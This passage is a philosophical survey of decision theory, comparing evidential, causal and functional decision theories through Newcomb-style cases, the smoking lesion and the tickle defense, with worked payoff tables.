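Splitting a choice into stages can also work against EDT. Wells begins with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can look into the opaque box for free or pay not to look. A follower of EDT who looked would take both boxes whatever she saw, and taking both is a sign that the opaque box is empty. With $1,000 in the transparent box and a predictor that is right 90 percent of the time, she expects $101,000 if she looks and $900,000, less the fee, if she does not. She will therefore pay up to $799,000 not to look. She still wins more on average than a follower of CDT, so this case does not support an argument that following CDT makes agents richer.

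Wells gets one by returning to the game that Watson and Dudley played, with its $6,000 check or $4,000 invoice and its pointless $3,000 price. After the coin has landed, a predictor now forecasts whether the agent will buy the box, and then sets a light:

| | Predicted to take it for free | Predicted to buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Check in the box | On | On or off, by coin toss |
| Invoice in the box | On or off, by coin toss | Off |

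At stage one, she can look at the light for free or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. At stage two, she buys the box or takes it for free.

Eva follows EDT and Casey follows CDT, and each knows that she will still follow her theory at stage two. Suppose for simplicity that the predictor is never wrong. If Eva sees that the light is on, buying tells her that the box holds the check, for a sure gain of $3,000. Taking it for free leaves a one-in-three chance of the invoice, for an average of about $2,667. If the light is off, buying averages about −$3,667 and taking it for free brings a sure loss of $4,000. EDT therefore recommends buying whatever the light shows. (With a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time, Wells puts the values at $2,900 and $2,700 with the light on, and −$3,700 and −$3,900 with it off.)

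Across all rounds, however, buyers do worse, because they see the light off three times as often as they see it on:

| | Average with the light on | Average with the light off | Average over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the box | $3,000 (25% of rounds) | −$3,667 (75%) | −$2,000 |
| Takes it for free | $2,667 (75% of rounds) | −$4,000 (25%) | $1,000 |

Before she sees the light, Eva hopes to take the box for free, but she knows she will buy it if she looks, so looking is worth −$2,000 to her. If she pays the fee, she will take the box for free and average −$1,000, so she pays. Casey looks at the light, which doesn't change what she does, and takes the box for free. On average, Casey gains $1,000 a month and Eva loses $1,000.

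Wells holds that Eva and Casey have equal opportunities because the coin settles what is in the box before the predictor acts. Eva finds a check as often as Casey does. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor gives one-boxers more money to choose from, but this predictor controls only a light.

Defenders of EDT could say that Eva does worse than Casey because she cannot bind herself. If she could write both decisions on a card and have someone else carry them out, EDT would tell her to keep the $2,000 and take the box for free, and she would do as well as Casey. Wells answers that Casey cannot bind herself either, so this inability does not explain why Eva does worse. He adds that if Eva could make sure she followed CDT in this game, EDT would recommend doing so.

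### Ahmed's reply to Wells

Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, answers that Wells has not described a single decision problem in which followers of EDT end up poorer despite equal opportunities. He derives four possible problems from the example and claims that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each. According to Weatherson, Ahmed objects that Eva and Casey hold different beliefs at stage one about what they will do at stage two. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with Ahmed on this point, although they reject EDT.

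Ahmed's reply partly succeeds. Given what Eva expects of herself, paying the fee is no mistake, and a follower of CDT who expected to switch to EDT before stage two would pay it too. Once the light is visible, buyers also do no worse than others who see the same light. But Eva expects to buy the box only because she follows EDT and knows it. If the test compares theories, her expectation is an effect of her theory, and so is the $2,000 she spends because of that expectation. The reply therefore defends EDT when the test compares single acts, but not when it compares what people gain or lose by following a theory through the whole game. The reply also faces Weatherson's objection that the same standard would rule out the argument from wealth in Newcomb's problem.

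Ahmed claims as well that in another case, followers of CDT have the same opportunities as followers of EDT and end up worse off.

### Weatherson's signaling game

Weatherson offers a game to which Ahmed's complaint does not apply. A fair coin lands, and a player called Chooser sees the result. She then publicly says "Up" or "Down", and a demon guesses how the coin landed. He has already predicted, almost without error, what Chooser would say after heads and what she would say after tails. He uses that prediction and what she actually says to make his guess. If they tell him nothing about the coin, or if she surprises him, he tosses a coin of his own. Her payoffs, in units of utility, are these:

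| Coin | Chooser says | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, every theory recommends Up. After tails, the values of the options depend on what the demon predicted. If he expected Up, he has to guess at random, and Up averages 34 while Down averages 22. If he expected Down, he takes Up to mean heads and Down to mean tails, so Up brings 40 and Down brings 44. EDT values each option as if the demon had predicted it, so it compares 34 for Up with 44 for Down and recommends Down. On the version of CDT that Gallow defends, Chooser adds each option's two values, getting 74 for Up and 66 for Down, so she says Up.

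A follower of EDT gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. A follower of Gallow's theory always says Up, so the demon has to guess. She averages 220 after heads and 34 after tails, or 127 overall. When the coin lands tails, both players believe the same things about the game and about what they would have done after heads. A difference in belief therefore doesn't explain the EDT follower's lower average.

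Yet the follower of EDT does better after tails, the only time the two act differently. The other player's whole lead comes from rounds that land heads, when both say Up but the demon can read only the follower of EDT. As in Newcomb's problem, a disposition brings a reward that the act does not cause. Weatherson makes the same point by varying the payoff of 400. Replacing it with any positive number leaves both theories' advice unchanged, but below 60 the follower of EDT has the higher average. So the winner of the test depends on a payoff that neither player considers after tails, when they disagree.

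### Paying to see more red lights

Isaacs and Levinstein describe a case without a predictor. John's captors toss a fair coin. They will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. A device shows him a light in each of two rounds. If the coin landed heads, the light is green with a probability of 90 percent and red otherwise. If it landed tails, these probabilities are reversed. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that it shows red in any later round. His captors erase his memory after each round, and he is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red. He now sees a red light and does not know which round it is.

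Paying cannot change how the coin landed, so CDT and FDT both advise against it. EDT recommends it. If John pays now, he has evidence that he would also have paid earlier, and then this red light may be one that he rigged. Imagine 200 prisoners like him, of whom the coin condemns exactly half. The number of times they see red depends on whether they pay:

| | Red lights seen by prisoners who go free | Red lights seen by prisoners who face torture | Share seen by prisoners who face torture |
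|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | 20 | 180 | 90% |
| Everyone pays | 29 | 189 | 86.7% |

John should therefore be 90 percent sure of torture if he does not pay and 86.7 percent sure if he does, and he values that difference at far more than a dollar. But his captors torture 100 of the 200 prisoners either way. Isaacs and Levinstein conclude that payers only make the bad news weaker evidence of torture, by arranging to receive it more often. They compare this to a company that warns its customers of coming migraines and, for an extra charge, also sends them false warnings at random.

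Some philosophers would dispute the percentages because they hold that John, who cannot tell which round he is in, learns only that he sees red at least once. On that view, his probability of torture is about 84 percent whether or not he pays, and EDT advises him to keep his dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid the dispute by adding a second coin, which decides whether the bright or the dim light comes first. John then never has the same experience twice, and all the major views yield 86.7 and 90 percent.

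John's case is stronger evidence against EDT than Wells's game. Eva pays to avoid making a worse choice later, while John's dollar affects none of his later choices except whether to pay again. His case also has an advantage over the better-known termite letter, because John only has to predict himself. A defender of EDT can still say that the right average is over red lights, because seeing a red light is John's only evidence. Payers do better on that average, but only because each condemned prisoner appears in it more often.

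### What a defeat in one case can show

Weatherson's claim that almost any two theories can each beat the other in some case holds for CDT and EDT, but the two lose in different kinds of cases. A single choice can make followers of CDT poorer if somebody has predicted it, but no single choice can do this to followers of EDT if the test compares only people with the same information. The cases against EDT all use a wider group. Wells and Weatherson average over everyone who enters the game, whatever light or coin they later see, and Isaacs and Levinstein count prisoners instead of red lights.

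The claim is less secure for FDT. Its followers choose the rule with the best average result over the whole game. If the predictors work by modeling how these agents decide, they would buy Ahmed's coin toss, take Wells's box for free, always say Up in Weatherson's game and keep John's dollar. A tester could make them poorer by rewarding people for the theory they hold, which Greene's rules for a fair test exclude, or by starting the comparison after the agent has learned something that her rule ignores. Weatherson aims his argument at theories that judge an act by what can still follow from it, and he does not claim to have refuted theories like FDT. He says that the test by outcomes really shows which theory it would have been best to adopt at the outset.

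If losing in one case refuted a theory, Newcomb's problem would refute CDT and Wells's game would refute EDT. A defender of EDT who relies on average wealth in Newcomb's problem has to explain why it does not count in Wells's game, and Wells has to explain why it counts in his game but not in Newcomb's problem. He answers that only his game gives everyone the same chances. But that does not help CDT in Ahmed's case, where Death leaves every traveler one safe city. Isaacs and Levinstein point out that any sensible theory does best by its own standard of success, so the strongest objection to a theory is a case that makes its standard look foolish. John's case does this to EDT, since he pays for a lower probability of torture while his captors torture just as many prisoners.

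## Newcomb's problem with decision theories as the thing tested

Weatherson remarks that the test by outcomes shows which decision theory it would have been best to adopt. This can also be read as a proposal to test theories by asking which is best to adopt, and Greene had already built a method around that question. He thinks theorists should first find out what a decision theory does for the people who use it, then look for underlying principles.

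He takes the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if they name the same side. The axioms of game theory give no reason to prefer either side, so the textbook advice is to pick at random, which wins half the time. But most people say heads, and if nine in ten do, two strangers match 82 percent of the time. Schelling concluded that the best rule the players can find is a rational rule, whatever its justification.

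### Greene's experiment

Greene proposes three steps. The tester first describes the agent's beliefs in as much detail as the problem needs, then imagines a situation in which those beliefs are accurate, so that nobody does badly because of a false belief. Finally, the tester works out the average results of different acts, or of different decision theories, in that situation.

The second step deals with the objection that an experiment seems to show only how an agent would actually fare, while most decision theorists hold that what she ought to do depends on what she believes. Nozick, for example, says that the agent has "enormous confidence" in the being that predicts her choice. If her confidence is misplaced, taking one box may bring her nothing. Greene points out that anyone who says one-boxers end up richer has already assumed that the predictor is as good as the agent thinks. He generalizes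 this assumption into a rule that an outcome's actual chance matches the probability the agent gives it. He allows that some problems may not fit the rule, but sees no reason for that to affect the verdict in problems that do.

The third step requires deciding what to vary. Greene illustrates this with James Joyce's version of Newcomb's problem. On Monday, a rich psychologist stops a woman on her way to the bank and offers her $1,000. He tells her that on Friday he put $1,000,000 into her account if he expected her to refuse the offer, and nothing if he expected her to accept. Refusing corresponds to taking one box, and accepting corresponds to taking both.

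Suppose the psychologist is right 99 percent of the time about each kind of person. To compare acts, a tester starts on Monday, when each account either contains the million or does not. She tells some people to accept and others to refuse, in a way the psychologist could not have foreseen. Those who accept end up $1,000 richer on average than those who refuse, however many accounts contain the million.

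A tester who wants to compare theories has to start before Friday. She gives some people a theory that recommends refusing and others a theory that recommends accepting, and then lets the psychologist study them. The first group nearly always gets the million, and the second nearly always gets only the thousand. Defenders of EDT can run yet another trial, in which the tester assigns nothing and simply records what people choose and how much they end up with. The averages are:

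| What the tester does | Average for refusing | Average for accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Assigns acts on Monday, when half the people have the million | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Assigns theories before Friday | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Assigns nothing and records what people choose | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The last two trials give the same figures, but only the one that assigns theories measures an effect. The other measures a correlation, which may exist even when an agent's way of choosing doesn't influence the outcome. This is why Greene can recommend both one-boxing here and smoking in the smoking lesion case, where no decision theory affects who has the lesion.

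On this account, a one-boxer can still think about causes. Greene says that one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about what the experiment should vary, and that treating Newcomb's problem as a dispute about how to define expected utility is a distraction.

Greene prefers to vary the theory when judging whether a choice is rational. Weak abilities, false beliefs and bad luck can all keep a person from getting what she wants, but he finds it odd to count her rationality as a further handicap. He thinks that if people have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, those who tend to do best should be the most rational. He also rejects the excuse that the predictor rewards irrationality, because the predictor pays people he expects to refuse $1,000, whatever their reasons for refusing. Greene thinks anyone who judges rationality by the effects of acts should simply accept that rational people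 end up worse off.

When the tester assigns the theories, the theories cause the one-boxers' better opportunities, so Wells's reply about equal opportunity does not explain away the gap in this trial. Wells can still argue that causing oneself to have good opportunities is different from choosing well once one has them.

Varying the theory can also give a clear result where varying the act does not. In Ahmed's case, the man keeps changing his estimate of where Death is waiting, so the tester has no settled probabilities to build into a trial of acts. A trial of theories is simple, and it favors any theory that recommends paying for the coin toss.

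The method applies only if adopting a theory can influence the outcome. Greene says that if the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born, the tester would be studying whatever produced the agent.

### Gauthier, McClennen and Meacham

Greene's experiment can show that a theory does well, but it does not provide such a theory. Several philosophers had already tried to construct a theory that would make its followers successful in cases like Newcomb's problem.

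David Gauthier described an agent he called a constrained maximizer, who considers what it would have been best to plan earlier as well as what is best now. Greene restates the proposal as a rule that an agent should perform an act if, at some earlier time, following a plan that includes it maximizes expected utility. This rule can give conflicting answers because it does not specify which earlier time counts. On the Thursday before the psychologist makes his prediction, the best plan is to refuse his offer, because that plan can influence what he does on Friday, but on Sunday the best plan is to accept.

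In his later work, Gauthier held that it is rational to carry out a plan only if doing so leaves the agent better off than if she had never committed herself to it. According to Greene, this rule works for assurances but not for threats. Someone who gets help by promising to pay for it is usually better off after paying than if she had made no promise. But someone whose threat has failed makes things worse for herself by carrying it out. Under Gauthier's later rule, carrying it out would be irrational, so anyone who can predict that she will follow the rule has no reason to fear the threat.

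Edward McClennen's resolute chooser avoids the question of which time counts. She resolves to follow the plan she sees is best, and later acts on that resolution. She does well in Newcomb's problem if she hears about the prediction in advance. But in the usual version, she learns of the prediction only when she faces the boxes. She has had no chance to resolve anything, so under McClennen's theory she should take both. Greene concludes that a successful theory has to rely on the commitments an agent would have made, whether or not she had the chance to make them.

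Christopher Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) proposes a theory of this kind. It begins with cases in which people do badly because they cannot commit themselves to a course of action. In one of them, Satan divides an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, all within two minutes. The first piece is half the apple and worth half a unit to her, the second is a quarter and worth a quarter of a unit, and so on. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, a loss of 10 units.

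Taking one more piece never turns a finite number of pieces into an infinite one, whatever Eve does about the others. Each piece therefore makes her better off, and she should take it according to both CDT and EDT. She eats the whole apple, gains 1 unit and loses 10, so she ends up 9 units worse off than if she had eaten nothing. This happens even though nobody has predicted her choices or rewarded anyone for being irrational.

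Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who devised the case, defend the standard theories by arguing that Eve would have been fine if she could have bound herself to stop. Meacham replies that this amounts to saying she would have been fine in a different situation. One could give the same reply to the claim that followers of EDT lose Wells's two-stage game only because they cannot bind themselves.

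Meacham's own theory tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do. It compares strategies, where a strategy specifies an act for every decision problem she could face, and gives each one a value that he calls its cohesive expected utility:

$$CoEU(S) = \sum_w ic(w : S)\cdot u(w)$$

Here $S$ is a strategy, $w$ is a way the world could be, and $u(w)$ is how much she values it. $ic(w:S)$ is the initial probability of $w$ if she follows $S$. The colon leaves open whether "if" has CDT's causal meaning or EDT's evidential meaning. Meacham suggests that the initial probabilities are best understood as the ones she ought to have with no evidence. What she has learned still affects what she does, because a strategy can prescribe different acts for different states of belief.

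Greene checks the theory against Newcomb's problem, where he thinks a good theory should recommend taking one box, and the lesion case, where he thinks it should recommend smoking. If the colon is read evidentially, the theory gives the wrong answer about smoking. If it is read causally, the theory gives the right answer about smoking, but its answer in Newcomb's problem depends on when the prediction is made. A strategy of one-boxing can bring about the million only if the prediction has not yet been made, and an agent without any evidence does not know whether it has.

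Let $q$ be the probability she gives to being at a time before the prediction, and suppose that the predictor is almost perfect. Compared with a strategy of two-boxing, one-boxing costs her $1,000 and gives her a probability $q$ of gaining $1,000,000, so it is the better strategy only if $q$ is greater than 0.001. Greene doubts that an agent with no evidence has any definite probability to give. Even if she did, changing the date of the prediction could change Meacham's advice, although people whose theory recommended one-boxing would still end up richer.

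Greene suggests that FDT might solve this problem, since its advice does not depend on whether the prediction is in the past.

### What makes a test fair

A trial of theories is easy to rig, and Greene's rule against rewards that refer to the theory itself is meant to prevent this. If a demon killed everyone who followed CDT, followers of every other theory would do better. Greene compares this to a drug trial in which somebody poisons all the patients who receive the treatment and none who receive the placebo. Newcomb's problem satisfies this rule because the predictor cares only about which boxes the agent will take. If she foresees that a follower of CDT will lapse and take one box, she puts the million in that box.

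Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar distinction. They imagine a theory that tells people to pick whichever option comes first alphabetically, and a predictor who rewards exactly the people who follow it. Nobody would adopt the theory because of that reward. They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behavior in that problem.

This definition seems to exclude more than Greene's rule does. Suppose a mind reader gives $1,000,000 to anyone she predicts would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The reward depends on an act, not a theory, so Greene's rule appears to permit it. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, the reward is unfair because it depends on what the agent would do in a different problem.

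Yudkowsky and Soares admit that their definition needs more work. Suppose that Fiona follows FDT, and that players lose a game if they take the same action as a copy of Fiona. The outcome depends only on what the player does, but Fiona always loses, while followers of other theories may win. Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer to compare her result with that of a CDT follower who has to act differently from a copy of himself. They have no general method for matching games in this way.

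They say they have not been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that the theories disagree about what an outcome depends on. Defenders of EDT can say that an outcome depends on an act if the act is evidence about the outcome, and by that standard EDT will often beat FDT. Defenders of CDT will say that the outcome of Newcomb's problem also depends on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent cannot control, so the problem is not fair. Schwarz grants that on some reading FDT does best in many fair problems, but he thinks this reading is tailored to FDT.

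This objection applies less to Greene. His rule excludes only rewards that refer to a theory, and his trial measures what adopting a theory causes, which defenders of CDT already know how to interpret. But he still has to explain why the average should include everyone who might have faced a problem, not just those who do.

A case of blackmail from Yudkowsky and Soares shows how much this matters. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a damaging secret unless her victim pays $1,000. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and once the program is running she cannot stop it herself. She therefore starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Suppose that she is always right about people who would pay, but wrongly expects payment from 0.09 percent of those who would refuse. These are the average losses:

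| | Everyone she considers blackmailing | Only those she blackmails |
|---|---|---|
| People who would pay | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| People who would refuse | $900 | $1,000,000 |

FDT recommends refusing, even to someone who has already received the demand, because refusers lose less on average across the whole population. If the error rate were above 0.1 percent, FDT would recommend paying. CDT and EDT recommend paying whatever the error rate, since a victim who has received the demand can only choose between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000.

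Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. He concedes that it makes sense to count how an agent's disposition affects which problems she faces. An engineer who wanted to build an agent with the most utility over its lifetime would certainly count this, but would also have to consider whether somebody wanted to punish followers of FDT. Schwarz prefers to compare how well theories do across a wide range of decision problems, no matter how those problems came about. He admits that he cannot prove his test is better.

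He also points out that the engineer could change what the agent wants instead of how she reasons. A proud follower of CDT who would rather be ruined than give in will also refuse to pay, so blackmailers will leave her alone. This may be the better design, but it is not an alternative to FDT in Greene's trial, where everyone has the same goals.

### The best way to choose and the right act

MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that defenders of FDT confuse standards of right action with decision procedures. A standard of right action is an account of what makes an act right, while a decision procedure is a method for deciding what to do. In chess, for example, a player wins by checkmating her opponent, but she will play badly if she thinks only about checkmate. She does better with rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. Following the best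 procedure may sometimes lead to the wrong act.

According to MacAskill, CDT and EDT are standards of right action. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly defend FDT as the procedure that will bring an agent the most utility over her lifetime, so it is odd to present it as a rival to the other two. He also complains that their claim that FDT "gets more utility" changes its meaning from one passage to the next. He finds them saying that:

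- agents who follow FDT get more utility than agents who follow other theories;
- they get more on average if they face the same problem repeatedly;
- they get more in expectation, without a statement of when or how to calculate the expectation;
- FDT tends to achieve more in practice;
- FDT does better in fair problems;
- an act can be right because of the utility the agent would get in possible worlds other than her own.

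(In a comment, Abram Demski proposes a further meaning, which is the expected utility of a policy judged from the prior.)

MacAskill argues that none of these claims supports FDT. The procedure that does best over a lifetime depends on the world. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would want his daughter to follow some other theory. If she might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope that she followed EDT. Nobody could carry out the calculations of CDT, EDT or FDT at every moment, so the best procedure for a human being would be a collection of rules of thumb. Nobody has defined a fair problem either, and the theories give different answers about which of them does better even in the standard examples.

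Greene answers several of these points in his earlier paper. His rule against rewards that refer to a theory excludes the burning. The gene is no reason to adopt EDT, because assigning people to follow EDT would not change who has the gene. A father who hopes that his daughter follows EDT is hoping for good news about her genes. Greene also distinguishes two kinds of trial, both of which test rationality but under different conditions. In one, the agents can calculate without limit. In the other, the tester specifies how well they can think and how much time they have, and a rule of thumb may well win.

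Greene does not expect any theory to do best in every fair problem. He claims that the rational act is the one recommended by a theory that does best under the conditions being studied. This makes MacAskill's point about the world less damaging, but it means the verdict can depend on which problems the tester includes.

MacAskill suggests that we can get what is attractive about FDT by applying CDT to everything. On this view, an act or disposition is right if it has the best expected effects. In the psychologist's experiment, it is right to be a person who would refuse the $1,000, if being such a person influences the deposit, but it is still right to accept the money on Monday. MacAskill sees no contradiction, because the first judgment is about a disposition and the second is about an act.

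He and Greene could therefore agree about the result of every trial and still give the woman on her way to the bank opposite advice. Greene tells her to refuse, because he does not think that being rational should make people poorer. MacAskill can reply that people become poorer because they have the wrong disposition, which his view also criticizes. To settle this, they would need an argument about whether a good disposition makes the acts that come from it rational, not more data on how the two groups fare. Gauthier held that it does, but later abandoned that view.

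### An evolutionary trial

Most comparisons of decision theories are made on paper, but *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) describes a computer simulation in which agents that choose in different ways compete, and the successful ones multiply. An agent's type can affect how others treat her, because the players get imperfect information about each other before they act. Topper compares this to how people reveal something about themselves through their faces and manner, as in poker.

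The program pairs agents at random to play a game and records how much utility each one earns. Topper's sample settings are a population of 10,000 and 100 rounds of play per generation. The program then copies 1 percent of the agents, tending to pick those who earned the most, and removes 1 percent, tending to pick those who earned the least. It also gives 0.1 percent of the agents a new type at random and repeats the process for many generations.

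The first of the three games is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. Each gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other player gets 1. A third of the agents always defect, a third always cooperate and a third follow FDT. The defectors stand in for followers of CDT, which recommends defecting when the game is played once. Before choosing, each player receives a signal about the other's type. The signal is right 90 percent of the time and indicates each of the two wrong types 5 percent of the time.

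Topper reports that FDT performs well in classical games of this kind, and the payoffs suggest why. Suppose that followers of FDT cooperate only when the signal says that the other player follows FDT too. In the first generation, the expected earnings per game would be:

| | Against defectors | Against cooperators | Against followers of FDT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defectors | 4.00 | 10.00 | 4.30 | 6.10 |
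| Cooperators | 1.00 | 7.00 | 1.30 | 3.10 |
| Followers of FDT | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.70 | 6.80 |

Followers of FDT earn slightly less than defectors when they play against defectors or cooperators, because a false signal sometimes leads them to cooperate. They more than make up for this when they play each other. If the cooperators died out, followers of FDT would still earn more than defectors as long as they were more than about 6 percent of the population. Below that, they would meet each other too rarely to recover what they lose through false signals.

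Topper hopes that such a contest will dissolve some of the philosophical questions about what it means to be rational. It avoids one weakness of the argument from wealth in Newcomb's problem, because nobody has to imagine how an agent's disposition influences what she gets. Successful types spread because of how their members play and how other players respond to them.

But the prisoner's dilemma may violate Greene's rule. The signal gives the other player's type, and followers of FDT cooperate with players it identifies as followers of FDT. A newcomer who behaved exactly as they do, but whose signal gave a different type, would usually face defection. In some games, Topper's signal instead predicts the other player's act, which is closer to what Newcomb's predictor does.

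The result also depends on which theories compete. Topper leaves out EDT because of its problems and its unpopularity, although its followers are the ones who get rich in Newcomb's problem. The prisoner's dilemma also includes no followers of CDT who care about the other player, though Schwarz's engineer might build such agents. Even if FDT took over the whole population, a defender of CDT could accept the result, because before the games begin, CDT itself would recommend acquiring a disposition that leads other players to cooperate.

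## The smoking lesion

In Newcomb's problem, an agent's way of choosing can win her a million dollars, because a predictor studies it before filling the boxes. The smoking lesion puzzle has a similar correlation between choice and outcome, but the agent's way of choosing doesn't influence the outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares trace the puzzle to the philosopher Brian Skyrms in 1980, and Greene uses a 2007 version by Andy Egan.

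In Egan's version, Susan is deciding whether to smoke. She believes that smoking and lung cancer are correlated only because a condition tends to cause both. Among people who have the condition, smokers get cancer no more often than abstainers do, and the same is true among people who don't have it. Susan would rather smoke than abstain, whether or not she is going to get cancer.

Smoking causes lung cancer in reality, but the puzzle is about what Susan should do in a fictional world where it does not.

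### One population, two comparisons

Suppose that the condition is a lesion, and that everyone who has it gets cancer and nobody else does. Cancer costs a person 1,000,000 units of utility, and smoking is worth 1,000 to everyone. In a population of 800, half the people smoke. The lesion is present in 80 percent of the smokers and 20 percent of the abstainers:

| | With the lesion | Without the lesion | Average |
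|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 320 people at −999,000 | 80 people at 1,000 | −799,000 |
| Abstainers | 80 people at −1,000,000 | 320 people at 0 | −200,000 |

Abstainers are better off than smokers by 599,000 on average. But smokers are better off by 1,000 both among people with the lesion and among people without it. Abstainers do better on average only because four in five smokers have the lesion, compared with one in five abstainers. The extra cases of cancer lower the smokers' average by 600,000, and the pleasure of smoking raises it by only 1,000.

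Now suppose that a tester assigns decision theories at random, as in Greene's trial of theories. Half the people get a theory that recommends smoking, and the other half get one that recommends abstaining. The lesion still forms in half the population, but it has no influence on who gets which theory, so half of each group has it:

| | Share with the lesion | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned a theory that recommends smoking | 50% | −499,000 |
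| Assigned a theory that recommends abstaining | 50% | −500,000 |

The order reverses because people in the first comparison chose for themselves whether to smoke, and the lesion influenced their choice. That comparison was therefore largely between people with the lesion and people without it. When people are randomly assigned to smoke or abstain, both groups have the same rate of cancer, and the only difference left is the pleasure of smoking.

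A trial that assigned acts instead of theories would give the same two averages. The two kinds of trial give different results in Newcomb's problem only because the predictor responds to how people are disposed to choose, and the lesion is not affected by that disposition.

Greene concludes that Susan should smoke, and that any theory on which she should abstain is irrational. Most philosophers agree that she should smoke, but he thinks they usually rely on an intuition about the case or on axioms they find intuitive. His own reason is that abstaining would deprive her of the pleasure of smoking without preventing cancer. He adds that Susan must believe her decision theory never influenced the lesion. If it did, her problem would be a version of Newcomb's problem.

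### What the three theories recommend

CDT recommends smoking. Whatever probability Susan gives to having the lesion, smoking does not change it, so she gains 1,000 by smoking.

EDT, applied directly to the population's statistics, recommends abstaining. It gives smoking an expected utility of −799,000 for Susan and abstaining −200,000. Because cancer is a thousand times as bad as smoking is good, EDT would tell her to abstain even if the lesion were just over 0.1 percentage points more common among smokers. Lewis called this kind of reasoning "managing the news", because Susan would be giving up a real pleasure to get evidence of good health.

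FDT also recommends smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that whether the agent develops cancer does not depend on a prediction of her decision, so an agent who follows FDT considers her risk of cancer to be the same whatever her decision procedure outputs.

Their own version of the puzzle is more complicated, because people without the lesion slightly dislike smoking and nobody can tell which desires the agent has. If she follows FDT, she finds smoking better by p × $1,000, where p is the probability that she has the lesion, and therefore the probability that the procedure whose output she is choosing controls what she does. Her risk of cancer is the same whichever option she chooses, so it does not affect the comparison.

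Gibbard and Harper argued that a rational agent cannot both take one box and smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares show that relabeling taking both boxes as smoking, and an empty box as death, turns the probabilities of Newcomb's problem into those of the lesion case. So an agent who takes one box under EDT should also abstain from smoking, and an agent who takes both under CDT should also smoke.

Yudkowsky (2010) argued that the cases still differ in an important way. Before the prediction is made, a follower of CDT would gladly bind herself to take one box, but she would refuse to bind herself to avoid smoking, because this would not make cancer any less likely. She can see this difference by CDT's own standard, so recognizing it does not require accepting FDT.

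A commenter in an online discussion titled *The Smoking Lesion* adds that the disposition to smoke, unlike the disposition to take both boxes, does no harm itself and only shares a cause with the bad outcome. Another participant still says that anyone who wants to win should take one box and not smoke. This would be right if winning meant belonging to the group with the higher average, but then the random trial would be irrelevant.

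### Whether the puzzle is fair to EDT

Yudkowsky and Soares call the puzzle "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. If Susan lived among followers of EDT who reasoned as she does, none of them would smoke, so smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. For her statistics to be accurate, the other people must decide in a different way than she does, without her knowing it.

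This complaint also affects the random trial. Everyone assigned to EDT abstains, with or without the lesion, so they can't infer anything about their health from abstaining. If they knew this, and knew that the few who smoked by accident were no more likely to have the lesion, EDT would recommend smoking. They abstain only if they apply statistics from a population that chose differently. But Greene requires agents in a fair test to have accurate beliefs, so the −500,000 is doubtful as a measure of EDT, though it fairly measures the policy of abstaining.

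The puzzle remains if Susan has good statistics about people in general and no reason to think she is unusual. Under EDT, she should still abstain. Defenders of EDT then have to say either that abstaining is right or that Susan knows something about herself that makes the statistics irrelevant.

### The tickle defense

Most defenders of EDT who discuss the case take the second course. Their argument, known as the tickle defense, comes mainly from Ellery Eells. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger credits Richard Jeffrey with a related attempt to answer causal concerns from within EDT.

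The defense begins with how the lesion causes smoking. Presumably it makes the agent want a cigarette, and she can notice that craving before she decides. The craving is evidence that she has the lesion, but once she has noticed it, her decision gives her no further evidence about the lesion.

Suppose that 350 of the 400 people with the lesion crave cigarettes, as do 50 of the 400 people without it. Of those who have the craving, 90 percent smoke, and of those who don't, 10 percent do. These assumptions reproduce the original figures of 80 and 20 percent:

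| | Smokers | Smokers with the lesion | Abstainers | Abstainers with the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the craving | 360 | 315 (87.5%) | 40 | 35 (87.5%) |
| Lacks the craving | 40 | 5 (12.5%) | 360 | 45 (12.5%) |
| Everyone | 400 | 320 (80%) | 400 | 80 (20%) |

If Susan notices the craving, her probability of having the lesion is 87.5 percent whether or not she smokes. Under EDT, the expected value of smoking is then −874,000 and that of abstaining is −875,000. If she notices that she lacks the craving, the values are −124,000 and −125,000. EDT recommends smoking in both cases, without appealing to causation.

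The name comes from an example in which an agent feels a tickle in her little finger exactly when the predictor has put the million in the box. The tickle tells her all she needs to know, so her choice adds nothing. An agent may not have such a convenient sign, but Eells thought that she always has access to a description of her own beliefs and desires, which philosophers call a metatickle. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the argument. Let $C$ be the common cause, $A$ the act and $T$ the metatickle. Eells first assumes that the common cause can affect her act only through her beliefs and desires:

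$$P(A \mid T \,\&\, C) = P(A \mid T \,\&\, {\sim}C)$$

If she is certain of $T$, she can drop it from the formula:

$$P(A \mid C) = P(A \mid {\sim}C)$$

Probabilistic independence runs in both directions, so her act is no evidence about the cause either:

$$P(C \mid A) = P(C \mid {\sim}A)$$

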